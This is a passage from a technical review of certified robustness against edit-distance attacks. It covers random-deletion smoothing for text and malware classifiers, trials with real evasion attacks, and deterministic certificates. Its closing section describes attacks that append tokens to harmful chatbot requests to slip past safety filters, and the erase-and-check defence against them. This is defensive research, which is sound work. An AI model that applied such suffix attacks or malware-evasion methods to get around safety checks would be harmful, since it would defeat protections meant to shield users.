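Most files within 137 edits of a working program would probably crash. Inserting a byte into the code moves everything after it, so jumps and data references point to the wrong places. An attacker can safely insert content between the headers and the first section, but only in multiples of a block size that the file specifies. Ponte and colleagues inserted 4,096 bytes there, the largest block size in their test files. Even the common block size of 512 bytes exceeds the median radius. With 137 edits, an attacker who needs a working program can mainly overwrite unused bytes, swap instructions for equivalents of the same length, or append bytes at the end.

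The certificate covers all these working files because they are within the radius. But the worst case that limits the radius may be a broken file that no attacker would use, so the smoothed detector may withstand much larger changes to working programs than the certificate guarantees.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues against any limit on the size of the attacker's change, because victims never look at a program's bytes and an attacker can add many with little drawback. It instead defines the attacker by a set of program transformations. This is closer to what malware authors do, but the defender has to list the transformations in advance, which an edit-distance certificate does not require.

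A certificate can also force a wrong label, as with "He likes cat" and "He hates cat". Two programs that download and run an update might differ only in the web address, and one address might belong to a criminal.

### Masking bytes and deleting instructions

Huang and colleagues also trained MalConv on files with randomly masked bytes. When the masked share equalled the deletion rate, deletion gave higher certified accuracy at every radius. For files this long, the two formulas give almost the same radius at the same score, so the difference must come mainly from the base classifiers. The masked network learned more slowly and ended with a higher training loss, even after Huang and colleagues limited the size of its gradients. At a rate of 90%, a pass through the training set took 1,692 seconds with masking and 354 with deletion.

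Another experiment used Ghidra, a disassembler, to find the machine instructions in each file, and treated each instruction as one token. Every other byte remained a single token. The results on Sleipnir2 were almost the same as for bytes. At 99.5% deletion, accuracy was 96.8% and the median radius was 137 tokens.

A radius of 137 instructions can cover more than 137 bytes, because replacing a whole instruction counts as one edit. But judging by the radii reported as shares of file length, grouping bytes into instructions reduced the number of tokens in the median file by only about 6%, so most tokens were still single bytes.

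The instruction certificate also applies to the sequence that the disassembler produces, and a small change to the bytes can alter this sequence a great deal. For example, the six bytes from the start of the report, 85 139 236 131 236 92, encode three instructions. If an attacker inserts the byte 104 in front, the processor interprets it as an instruction that takes the next four bytes as a number. The sequence then becomes

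104 85 139 236 131 | 236 | 92,

which is three entirely different instructions. One byte edit has become three instruction edits, so a radius in instructions does not guarantee the same radius in bytes.

### Larger radii for malicious files

The table shows the measured effect of lowering the voting threshold for "malicious" on Sleipnir2, at 99.5% deletion and with false alarms held at 0.5%.

| Threshold for "malicious" | Missed malware | Median radius, malicious files | Median radius, benign files |
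|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 137 | 137 |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 | 20 |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 | 10 |
| 1% | 7.1% | 582 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 506 | 0 |

The largest median radius is 582 bytes, more than four times that under a simple majority. A threshold of 5% seems the better choice because it gives almost the same radius for malware and leaves benign files some protection.

When the threshold is below 5%, malicious files lose many of their votes because a stricter cut-off is used to limit false alarms. The reported radii imply that the lower bound on the median malicious file's score falls from about 0.995 at a threshold of 5% to 0.956 at 1% and 0.926 at 0.5%. Between 1% and 0.5%, the drop in score outweighs the benefit of the lower threshold.

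### Certification time

An unsmoothed MalConv classifies either test set in about five minutes. Certification took between 65 and 500 hours of total machine time.

| Test set | Method | Total time | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | Byte deletion, 95% | 65 hours | 17 seconds |
| Sleipnir2 | Instruction deletion, 95% | 140 hours | 36 seconds |
| Sleipnir2 | Masking, 95% | 210 hours | 54 seconds |
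| VTFeed | Byte deletion, 97% | 500 hours | 65 seconds |

Running MalConv takes up little of this time. In a separate test on a 1 MB file at 99% deletion, making 1,000 copies took 8.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, while classifying them took 0.04 seconds on a graphics card. Huang and colleagues describe their code as unoptimised. A faster version could randomly choose the positions of the few surviving bytes, instead of deciding whether to delete each byte in turn.

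### Malware detectors since RS-Del

No study up to late 2026 appears to certify a larger edit distance for executable files. Later work has tested random deletion with other networks or certified different kinds of change.

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte and colleagues trained all 30 detectors on the same 600,000 files from 2017 or earlier, then tested them on held-out files from the same collection and on newer files from 2019 to 2022. They added random byte deletion to four networks. The table gives F1 scores (maximum 1), which combine the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct. Each cell lists the score without deletion, then with it. The last column gives the approximate time per file with deletion on an ordinary processor, calculated from the published speed scores.

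| Network | F1, files of the same period | F1, newer files | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.99, 0.96 | 0.52, 0.53 | 1.7 seconds |
| BBDnn | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.67, 0.58 | 3.0 seconds |
| AvastStyleConv | 0.78, 0.97 | 0.03, 0.53 | 1.9 seconds |
| NGramConv | 0.98, 0.93 | 0.70, 0.63 | 2.0 seconds |

Among the networks smoothed with deletion, BBDnn was the most accurate on files from the same period as the training data, even though it processes only the first 100 kilobytes of a file. MalConv is therefore no longer the obvious choice of base classifier. All four smoothed detectors did much worse on newer files. The best detector overall was a decision-tree model that uses features designed by malware experts. It scored 0.99 on files from the same period and 0.78 on newer files, but it has no certificate.

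These figures are not directly comparable with those in *RS-Del*. Ponte and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate at 1% for ordinary detectors but used a plain majority vote for the certifiable ones, because they thought tuning might interfere with certification. This exception was unnecessary for random deletion, since the proof allows any cut-off in the base classifier and any voting threshold.

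The evaluation also used only 100 copies per file and did not measure certified accuracy, because that would have required about 4,000. At the speeds in the table, 4,000 copies would take one to two minutes per file. BBDnn with deletion ranked 22nd of 30 overall, but 4th when the score excluded speed.

Zargarbashi and colleagues' single-copy check can reduce this computation, but they have not reported testing it on malware. It may fit malware poorly because its error guarantee requires a calibration sample that resembles the clean inputs the system will later receive, and software changes quickly, as the results on newer files show. The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so the wrongly approved files could be mostly malicious.

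*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) smooths a detector that uses 2,381 features extracted from each file. For each copy, the method blanks some groups of features and adds Gaussian noise to a few of the rest. The published radius is a Euclidean distance between feature lists, so it cannot replace a radius in bytes.

It also lacks a valid proof. Giri and colleagues take their formula from Cohen and colleagues, whose proof requires noise on every feature. In Giri and colleagues' main setting, a given feature is unchanged in about 72% of copies. A base classifier that reacts to a tiny change in that feature could therefore change about 72% of its votes, and so change the prediction.

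Other researchers have replaced random deletion with votes on contiguous pieces of the file. Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) argue in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* that removing scattered bytes is poorly suited to defending against attacks that inject content in blocks. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a similar vote over windows in *DRSM* to certify MalConv against contiguous changes.

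In commercial products, a certified network would probably be one layer of several. According to *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026), researchers commonly assume that such products first check files against known signatures, then apply a model to the unexecuted file, and finally run doubtful programs in an isolated environment. The last step often takes several seconds, less time than certification took in *RS-Del*. A certificate for the model would not cover the product's final verdict, which also depends on the other layers. For instance, products often recognise known safe programs by a hash, a short code computed from the whole file, and changing a single byte changes the hash.

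## Trials with real attacks

Attack trials give some evidence about robustness beyond the certified radius, where the certificate guarantees nothing. Researchers run published attack programs against a classifier, usually without limiting the number of edits, and count how often its prediction stays correct. The results apply only to the attacks tried, since a better search might succeed where those failed.

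In published trials, random deletion made text classifiers much harder to fool. On malware detectors, it stopped the smallest attacks, but large attacks often succeeded, and in two cases they succeeded more often than against a detector without smoothing.

### Five attacks on text classifiers

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each of five collections. They used Clare and BAE-Insert, which can add words; BERT-Attack and TextFooler, which replace words; and DeepWordBug, which changes characters within words. In these direct attacks, the program submits altered texts to the classifier and uses the classifier's confidence to choose the next change.

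Deletion and masking (RanMASK) each removed 90% of the words. To limit computation, Huang and colleagues used only 100 copies per prediction, but the attacks still took about 200 days in total on A100 graphics processors. The table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of texts that the classifier labels correctly both before and after the attack. Each cell lists the accuracy of the undefended classifier, then masking, then deletion.

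| Collection | Clare | BAE-Insert | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 29.5, 77.3, 67.9 | 58.5, 79.6, 78.1 | 29.0, 45.1, 54.4 | 22.1, 48.5, 56.1 | 43.5, 47.7, 56.9 |
| IMDB | 50.3, 85.5, 82.3 | 28.1, 81.9, 71.1 | 9.2, 52.4, 55.3 | 8.0, 53.0, 54.0 | 30.0, 45.9, 49.9 |
| SpamAssassin | 92.1, 95.4, 95.2 | 94.8, 96.0, 94.9 | 54.6, 93.5, 94.7 | 36.2, 93.9, 95.5 | 80.2, 92.1, 94.3 |
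| LUN | 91.5, 93.8, 95.3 | 80.1, 96.4, 96.6 | 57.2, 88.8, 92.4 | 64.6, 90.5, 93.9 | 78.5, 90.5, 93.3 |
| SatNews | 84.5, 91.2, 93.2 | 58.6, 91.2, 91.7 | 51.3, 74.5, 83.3 | 50.7, 80.7, 83.5 | 61.4, 80.8, 81.8 |

Both defences improved on the undefended classifier in every setting. The largest gain was on SpamAssassin under the TextFooler attack, where deletion raised accuracy from 36.2% to 95.5%. The IMDB film reviews were again the hardest case, and three of the five attacks cut accuracy with deletion from 87.9% to about 50–55%.

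Deletion beat masking in all 15 comparisons where the attack replaced words or changed characters, but in only four of the ten that used Clare or BAE-Insert. On AG News, deletion kept 54.4% and masking 45.1% under BERT-Attack, but under Clare deletion kept 67.9% and masking 77.3%. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the certificates, since only deletion has a guarantee against inserted words.

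### Did speed put deletion at a disadvantage?

Huang and colleagues stopped each attack after ten minutes and counted a time-out as a failed attack. This favours a slow classifier, because the attack can make fewer queries before the time runs out. On AG News, Clare made an average of 8,891 queries to the deletion classifier and 4,253 to the masking one. Huang and colleagues attribute deletion's weaker results to this difference.

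Huang and colleagues also tested deletion and masking on a fixed set of texts that Clare had already altered and that had fooled the undefended classifier. On AG News, deletion labelled 90.3% of these texts correctly and masking 90.4%, so the earlier gap of more than nine points disappeared. This suggests that deletion is not simply worse at handling Clare's edits.

A later trial in *AdaptDel* also supports the explanation. Huang and colleagues ran the same five attacks on 200 texts from each of three collections, but allowed each attack up to 3,000 queries and two hours. The next table shows robust accuracy on IMDB. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs and gives no certificate.

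| Attack | Deletion (CERT-ED) | AdaptDel | Masking | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clare | 67.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 73.5% |
| BAE-Insert | 69.0% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 73.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 58.0% | 57.5% | 53.5% | 6.0% |
| TextFooler | 53.0% | 48.5% | 43.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 54.0% | 54.0% | 49.5% | 48.5% |

Under BAE-Insert, masking fell from 81.9% in the first trial to 68.0%, while deletion fell only from 71.1% to 69.0%, so masking went from 10.8 points ahead to one point behind. This is what one would expect if the ten-minute limit had mainly protected the slower classifier.

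The explanation therefore looks right for IMDB. The evidence is weaker for AG News, because the later trial did not include it and the test with fixed texts did not search for attacks against either defence. With 200 texts, each figure also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

The second trial also casts doubt on the first trial's high scores under Clare. On IMDB, accuracy under attack fell from 82.3% to 67.5% with deletion and from 85.5% to 68.0% with masking, even though Clare was allowed only 3,000 queries instead of 10,000. Much of the apparent resistance must have come from the ten-minute limit. On SatNews, all of Clare's attacks on the two defended classifiers timed out, so the scores of 93.2% and 91.2% are their accuracies without an attack.

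### Larger certificates without better attack results

AdaptDel certifies larger radii than CERT-ED, which uses a fixed deletion rate, but it did not resist these attacks better. Across the three collections and five attacks, AdaptDel's robust accuracy was higher than CERT-ED's in one case, equal in three and lower in eleven. Most of the differences were small. On LUN and SpamAssassin, the robust accuracy of both methods stayed between 92% and 96% under every attack.

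Some of this variation comes from the random votes. FreeLB had 94% accuracy on IMDB before each attack, which suggests all five attacks started from the same texts. AdaptDel's accuracy before the attacks ranged from 86% to 89%, so the random copies alone can shift a result by a few points.

Huang and colleagues note that they chose the deletion rates to improve worst-case guarantees, which may not help against particular attack programs. They did not report attack results for AdaptDel+.

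FreeLB's results show why defences need to be tested against several types of attack. On IMDB, it did better than all the smoothed classifiers under Clare and BAE-Insert, but failed almost completely under BERT-Attack and TextFooler. On SpamAssassin, those two attacks reduced it to 57.5% and 51.0%, while the smoothed classifiers stayed at 93% or higher.

### Attacks prepared on another classifier

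In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target classifier, such as a spam filter, prepares a text against a different classifier and hopes it also fools the target. In *CERT-ED*, transfer attacks did far less damage than direct ones. On AG News, TextFooler's direct attack lowered the accuracy of the deletion defence by 36 points, while the transferred texts lowered it by less than five. Across all 25 combinations of dataset and attack, transferred texts lowered accuracy by between zero and 10.4 points.

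Huang and colleagues report that deletion beat masking in 20 of 25 direct settings and 18 of 25 transfer settings, or 38 of 50 in total. Their tables show only 19 direct wins, for a total of 37. Some margins are also tiny. On SpamAssassin, the percentages for Clare's transferred texts are consistent with a set of only 59 messages, with masking ahead by one message.

The five attacks in the Text-CRS experiments were also transfer attacks. The altered texts came from attacks on undefended classifiers, so the experiments did not measure how well Text-CRS resists an attacker who queries the smoothed classifier. They did include attacks that only reorder or only delete words, which the random-deletion trials left out. Certified accuracy on the altered texts averaged 81.7% but varied widely. With BERT on AG News, it was 93.6% for word substitution and 68.4% for deletion.

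Some successful attacks may also change a text's meaning, in which case a different prediction is not necessarily a mistake. Text-CRS used ChatGPT to compare altered texts with the originals, and it rated about 73% as similar in meaning. For reordered Amazon reviews, the figure was 53%.

Good results against transferred attacks are weak evidence of security. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) tested five malware defences with an attack that ignored part of each defence. The attack succeeded 3.3% of the time against the best defence, but according to the paper, such tests are not enough to measure robustness.

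### Which text results do the certificates cover?

At a deletion rate of 90%, the median certificates cover between two and six word edits, depending on the collection. The attack programs were not limited to that many edits, and Huang and colleagues do not report how many words the successful attacks changed. The number of edits is known only for the spam message from the start of the report, where the certificate covers Clare's edits. It is therefore unclear how many of the failed attacks a certificate would have ruled out, and the robust accuracies are only observations.

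Attacks can also succeed within the certified radius, because the certificate applies to exact scores while the trials used a vote of 100 copies. If an edited message has a true score of 0.6 for "spam", the smoothed classifier labels it as spam, but a vote of 100 copies gives the wrong label nearly 2% of the time. If the classifier draws new copies for each query, submitting 1,000 such messages would produce about 17 wrong votes on average, and one is enough for the attack to succeed. Some recorded successes may therefore be due to chance.

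### Six attack settings for malware detectors

In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues tested five published attacks, one of them under two levels of access, for a total of six settings. They used 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and about 100 from VTFeed. They ran each attack five times per file and counted it as successful if any run made the detector label the file as benign. The smoothed detector deleted 97% of bytes and again used 100 copies per prediction.

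The table lists attacks by type. "Full access" means the attacker can inspect the network's internals, while "outputs only" means the attacker sees only its results. Each cell gives the attack's success rates in three settings, in this order: against the undefended detector, against the smoothed detector directly, and against the smoothed detector using files prepared on the undefended one.

| Type of attack | Median edit | Sleipnir2 | VTFeed |
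|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields (HField), outputs only | 17 bytes | 0.6%, 0%, 0% | 1.0%, 0%, 0% |
| DOS header (HDOS), outputs only | 58 bytes | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Code displacement (Disp), outputs only | 17.2 KB | 0.8%, 0%, 0% | 10.9%, 0%, 0% |
| Code displacement (Disp), full access | 17.2 KB | 73.8%, 56.7%, 0.4% | 94.1%, 74.5%, 0% |
| Unused space (Slack), full access | 34.7 KB | 57.9%, 85.3%, 2.9% | 96.0%, 43.9%, 1.0% |
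| Added benign content (GAMMA), outputs only | 2.1 MB | 99.2%, 54.1%, 99.6% | 76.2%, 100%, 100% |

Huang and colleagues report that smoothing gave the lowest success rate for four of the six attacks. Against those four, the smoothed detector did at least as well as the undefended one on both collections. Of these four, the DOS-header attack was a tie because it never fooled either detector, and the header-field attack fooled the undefended detector on only about three Sleipnir2 files and one VTFeed file.

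The clearest improvement was against code displacement with full access, an attack that Huang and colleagues say had no known defence. The attack's success rate fell by about 17 percentage points on Sleipnir2 and 20 on VTFeed, but it still worked on three quarters of the VTFeed files.

The effect of smoothing on the other two attacks depended on the collection. The unused-space attack's success rate rose from 57.9% to 85.3% on Sleipnir2 but fell on VTFeed. Adding benign content became less successful on Sleipnir2 and more successful on VTFeed, where it worked on every file. Huang and colleagues suggest that both attacks change so much of the file that they obscure the signs of malware.

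The transferred files fit this explanation for added content but not for unused space. Files with added content fooled the smoothed detector almost every time, even though the attack had targeted a different network. Unused-space files prepared on the undefended detector succeeded in at most 2.9% of cases, so large changes of this type were not enough unless the attack targeted the smoothed detector.

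On Sleipnir2, attacks that add content succeeded more often when transferred (99.6%) than when run directly against the smoothed detector (54.1%). The direct search therefore missed successful changes it could have made, so the 54.1% figure understates the detector's vulnerability to this type of attack.

### Real attacks and the certified 128 bytes

The 128-byte guarantee in *RS-Del* is for a detector that deletes 99.5% of bytes. The detector tested against attacks deleted 97%, and its certificates cannot exceed 22 bytes. That limit covers the median header-field attack (17 bytes) but not the median DOS-header attack (58 bytes). Huang and colleagues write that both attacks tend to fall within their certificates, which is true only at the higher deletion rates. They published no attack results for the detector with the 128-byte guarantee.

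The other attacks are far outside either radius. Their median edits are about 130, 270 and 16,000 times 128 bytes, so all results for them are empirical, with no guarantee.

Raising the deletion rate enough to certify against the median code displacement attack would leave too little of a file to recognise malware. The attack edits 17.2 kilobytes, and because of the ceiling on certified edits, a detector could certify that many only if it kept about one byte in 25,000. That is about 10 bytes of the median Sleipnir2 file.

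In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte and colleagues argue that trials should measure detection as attacks grow stronger, instead of testing a single setting. Their robustness score is the area under the curve of detection rate against Levenshtein distance, divided by the area for perfect detection up to the largest distance observed. This makes attacks of different sizes comparable, but gives almost no weight to the small distances that a certificate covers. If the largest attack changed 2.1 megabytes, the first 137 bytes, the only range in which a certificate can rule out every attack, would account for less than 0.01% of the score.

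### Results from another research group

Other researchers have tested random deletion on three networks, with mixed results. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* reports attacks on 500 malicious files from BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs from 2019 and 2020. The table gives the percentage of attacked files that each network still detected without smoothing and with random deletion. When the trial used several attack sizes, the figures are for the largest.

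| Type of attack | MalConv | MalConvGCT | AvastConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding and unused space | 85.0, 73.8 | 70.2, 68.8 | 93.6, 89.2 |
| Inserted block | 35.6, 77.2 | 76.8, 84.8 | 31.2, 52.4 |
| Added benign content | 26.2, 91.8 | 93.8, 96.8 | 58.8, 74.6 |
| Enlarged sections | 22.2, 68.6 | 62.6, 58.0 | 20.6, 36.8 |
| Combined attack | 33.0, 66.0 | 81.0, 66.8 | 31.2, 29.2 |

Random deletion helped in nine of the 15 comparisons and hurt in six. With it, all three networks detected fewer files when the attack used padding and unused space, which is consistent with the poor Sleipnir2 result in *RS-Del*. The largest gain was for MalConv against added benign content, where detection rose from 26.2% to 91.8%.

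This may not be a fair test of RS-Del. The paper gives the probability of deleting a byte as 3% and attributes this setting to the original work, but the attack trials in *RS-Del* deleted 97% of bytes and kept 3%. If the 3% deletion figure is correct, the tested detectors kept nearly the whole file and could not have certified even one edit. If the researchers instead kept 3%, the paper describes the setting wrongly, but the comparison is closer to the original. The trial also used only 20 copies per prediction.

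The detection rates under the combined attack are also too favourable to the defender. This attack includes the enlarged-sections attack, so a perfect search would succeed at least as often. But the undefended MalConvGCT detected 81.0% of files under the combined attack and only 62.6% under enlarged sections alone, so the combined search missed changes that the simpler one found.

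## Guarantees computed without random sampling

In the experiments above, random deletion needs 5,000 classifier queries per input, and each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being invalid. Four other methods compute their guarantees without random copies, usually with far fewer queries, but each applies only to certain networks or certain attacks.

| Method | Base classifier | Edits covered | Work per input |
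|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the change per edit | Convolutional network | Character insertions, deletions and substitutions | One pass |
| Rewriting rules | LSTM | Edits on a list written in advance | Proportional to length |
| Chunk vote | Any | One overwritten or appended block | One query per chunk |
| Erase-and-check | Any | Added tokens | From a few queries to billions |

### Limiting how much one edit can change the output

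A neural network gives each class a numerical output, and the margin is the winner's lead over the runner-up. If one edit can change the margin by at most G, a margin of g gives a certified radius of floor(g/G). Such a limit is called a Lipschitz constant. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, derive one for convolutional networks that process text character by character. G is the product of three factors, one for each stage of the network:

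1. The network replaces each character with a vector. The factor is the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater.
2. A convolution combines the vectors in every window of neighbouring characters, using one weight matrix for each place in the window. The factor is the sum of the matrices' sizes.
3. The network sets negative results to zero, adds up the results of all windows and computes the class outputs. The factor is the distance between the two classes' output weights.

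Adding up the windows is what makes insertions manageable, because a window that only moves along contributes the same amount as before.

Ordinary training makes G far too large. On SST-2, G was between 129 and 2,850, and no text could be certified. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its factor during training, so that G is at most 1. A margin of 2.6 is then enough to certify two edits.

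On AG News, the most accurate version labelled 74.8% of items correctly. It certified 38.8% against one character edit and 13.9% against two. A check of every text one edit away, up to 85,686 per item, found that 62.1% were robust to one edit. This check took 29 seconds per item, while the certificate took about 0.01 seconds. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe their method as four to seven orders of magnitude faster than the alternatives, but their published times give a speed-up of about 900 to 165,000 times, or three to five orders.

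The method did much better on a collection of fake-news articles. Its accuracy was 96%, and it certified 89% of the articles against one edit and 4% against ten.

### A gap in the proof

The published limit does not hold for every insertion and deletion. An inserted character adds a vector and also shifts later characters by one place inside every window that spans the insertion, but the factor for the convolution accounts only for the added vector.

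Suppose a window covers 20 characters, with alternating weights of 1 and −1, and the text is a long run of "ababab", where a stands for ½ and b for −½. Each window that starts with an a totals 10, and the others total −10, which the network sets to zero. Inserting an extra a beside one in the middle shifts every later letter by one position, so terms partly cancel in windows that span the insertion. The sum over all windows falls by 45, but the formula allows a change of at most 20.

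Most of the experiments used windows of 10 characters. At that size too, a contrived network's margin can change by 13, although the formula allows only 10. Substitutions don't cause this problem, because they leave every other character in place.

This calculation is not in the paper, and it does not show that any certificate for the trained networks is wrong. In the exhaustive check, more AG News items were robust than the method certified, as expected if the certificates for one edit were correct.

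### Comparison with random deletion

*AdaptDel* (Huang et al.) describes this method's accuracy and guarantees as "significantly smaller" than those of random deletion. The published figures support this claim, even after allowing for the different units.

One character edit amounts to at most two word edits. For example, typing a space inside "claim" gives "cl aim", which is one substitution and one insertion. A radius of two word edits therefore covers any one character edit, and a radius of four covers any two character edits. The deletion figures below come from applying this rule to Zargarbashi and colleagues' results on AG News.

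| Method on AG News | Accuracy | Any one character edit | Any two character edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz limit | 74.8% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Random deletion of words | 91.0% | at least 75.2% | at least 38.2% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the base classifiers, since one is a single convolutional layer and the other is RoBERTa. Adding layers made the Lipschitz networks less accurate. The method also does not extend to transformers such as RoBERTa, because their tokenizers merge characters and their sensitivity to changes has no upper limit. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes it as a method for convolutional classifiers.

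Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the two methods by running RS-Del on the networks they had trained for the Lipschitz method, apparently without retraining them on shortened texts. On AG News, RS-Del certified only 4.6% of items against one character edit, compared with 38.8% for the Lipschitz method. On SST-2, RS-Del certified more, 22.4% compared with 14.6%. These results are weak evidence of how RS-Del performs as its designers use it, with networks trained on shortened inputs. The difference in speed is more informative. RS-Del took 1.7 seconds per item on the same AG News network, about 170 times as long as the Lipschitz method.

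### Lists of rewriting rules

A certificate in edit distance requires "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" to have the same label. A defender can avoid this by certifying only against a list of edits that should not change the label. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) presents ARC, a method that certifies LSTMs against such edits.

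Each rule specifies which words it applies to, what may replace them and how often an attacker may use it. In the paper's example, one rule deletes "to" or "the", and another replaces "movie" with "film" or "movies". If the attacker may use each rule once, "to the movie" has nine versions, including the original.

After each word, an LSTM updates a list of numbers called its state. ARC saves work in two ways:

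- It computes the state after a shared beginning only once. Three of the nine versions begin with "to the".
- It merges the states of different versions into intervals. If a number lies between 1 and 2 for some versions and between 10 and 12 for others, ARC records the interval from 1 to 12.

If the correct class scores highest for every combination of values in the final intervals, none of the versions can change the prediction. The intervals also contain values that no version produces, such as 5 in this example. ARC may therefore fail to certify a text that is safe, but the certificates it issues are valid.

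The main theoretical result is that, for a given set of rules, the number of LSTM steps grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Suppose a 200-word review contains "to" or "the" 20 times and the attacker may delete up to five of them. There are 21,700 possible versions, but the number of LSTM steps scales with 200 × 5. Zhang and colleagues also used ARC to train networks, and report that these networks withstood combinations of edits better than those trained with existing methods.

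ARC's guarantee covers only the listed edits, so it does not cover inserting "totally" into the spam message unless a rule allows that insertion. A rule that allowed any word to be inserted anywhere would be of little use because it would make the intervals too wide. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that if an attacker may replace any one character, intervals around the possible inputs contain every text of the same length.

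### Votes on fixed chunks of a file

*DRSM* divides a program file into chunks of equal size, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote. A block of p neighbouring bytes can touch at most

Δ = ceil(p/w) + 1

chunks of w bytes, where "ceil" means rounding up. Each changed chunk can reduce the winner's lead by two votes, so a malicious file stays classified as malicious if its lead is at least 2Δ and ties count as malicious.

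Suppose a 20-byte file consists of the bytes 85 10 139 236 repeated five times, and chunks are four bytes long. The base classifier labels a chunk malicious if it contains 139 directly followed by 236.

| Chunk | Original file | After inserting 144 at the front |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 10 139 236, malicious | 144 85 10 139, benign |
| 2 | 85 10 139 236, malicious | 236 85 10 139, benign |
| 3 | 85 10 139 236, malicious | 236 85 10 139, benign |
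| 4 | 85 10 139 236, malicious | 236 85 10 139, benign |
| 5 | 85 10 139 236, malicious | 236 85 10 139, benign |
| 6 | – | 236, benign |

Overwriting any four neighbouring bytes affects at most two chunks, so the file keeps at least a 3–2 majority for "malicious". But inserting one byte at the front shifts the chunk boundaries and changes the vote from 5–0 to 0–6.

The threat model in *DRSM* includes inserted bytes, but the formula counts only the chunks that the new block touches. The formula is therefore valid for overwritten blocks and for bytes added at the end of a file, but not for insertions elsewhere.

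*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* identifies this problem and offers a partial solution. Its method pads the headers and each section of the file with zeros so that each fills a whole number of chunks. Adding a new section, or extending an existing one at its end, then leaves the other sections' chunks unchanged. Padding does not help with an insertion inside a section, because the bytes after it in that section still move. If the 20 bytes in the example form one section, the vote still changes to 0–6.

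With 512-byte chunks and MalConv as the base classifier, this method was 96.1% accurate. It certified 93.5% of files against any overwritten block of up to a tenth of the file, and 40.3% against a block of 45%. *DRSM* used much larger chunks. With eight chunks of 256 kilobytes, it was 97.8% accurate and certified 40.9% of files against an overwritten block of up to 255 kilobytes. Using 24 smaller chunks lowered accuracy to 90.2%.

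Such blocks are far larger than the 137 bytes that RS-Del certifies for the median file, but RS-Del covers edits anywhere in the file, including insertions. For substitutions alone, small chunks can match RS-Del even when the changed bytes are scattered, because each byte lies in only one chunk. If all 483 chunks of a 247,000-byte file are classified as malicious, changing any 241 bytes still leaves a malicious majority of one. The method also needs little computation, since each byte passes through the network once.

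Trained networks can be less fragile than the classifier in the example. One attack in the *DRSM* trials enlarges the DOS header, which moves everything after it. The attack succeeded up to 72% of the time against detectors with 12 or fewer chunks, but at most 5% of the time against those with 16 or more.

### Erasing tokens and checking each version

Some attacks on chatbots leave a harmful request intact and add tokens that get it past the safety measures. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, detect the intact request with a procedure called erase-and-check. It applies a safety filter to the prompt and to every version with up to d tokens erased, and labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them.

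If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original request. So any request the filter flags on its own will still be flagged after the attack. The same procedure could protect a spam filter. For "claim your totally free prize today" and d = 1, it would check the message and the six versions with one word removed, one of which is the original spam.

For any d, the certified accuracy on harmful prompts equals the filter's accuracy on those prompts without an attack. On a standard collection of harmful requests, it was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. By comparison, an attack that appended 20 tokens had reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to as low as 16%. Llama 2's answers vary at random, so its 92% is an estimate from 60,000 samples, whereas DistilBERT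 always gives the same answer to the same text.

The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table gives the number of checks for a received prompt of 40 tokens.

| Position of the added tokens | d = 3 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 118 | 611 |
| Anywhere, not necessarily together | 10,701 | about 619 billion |

Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scatters its tokens through the prompt, so the settings that need less computation covered the attacks known at the time. They also tested a faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It detected more than 90% of attacked prompts but has no guarantee.

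The procedure does not certify safe prompts, and each additional check can raise a false alarm. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, it still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. The guarantee for harmful prompts fails if the attacker replaces or removes even one word of the request, because erasing tokens cannot restore the original.
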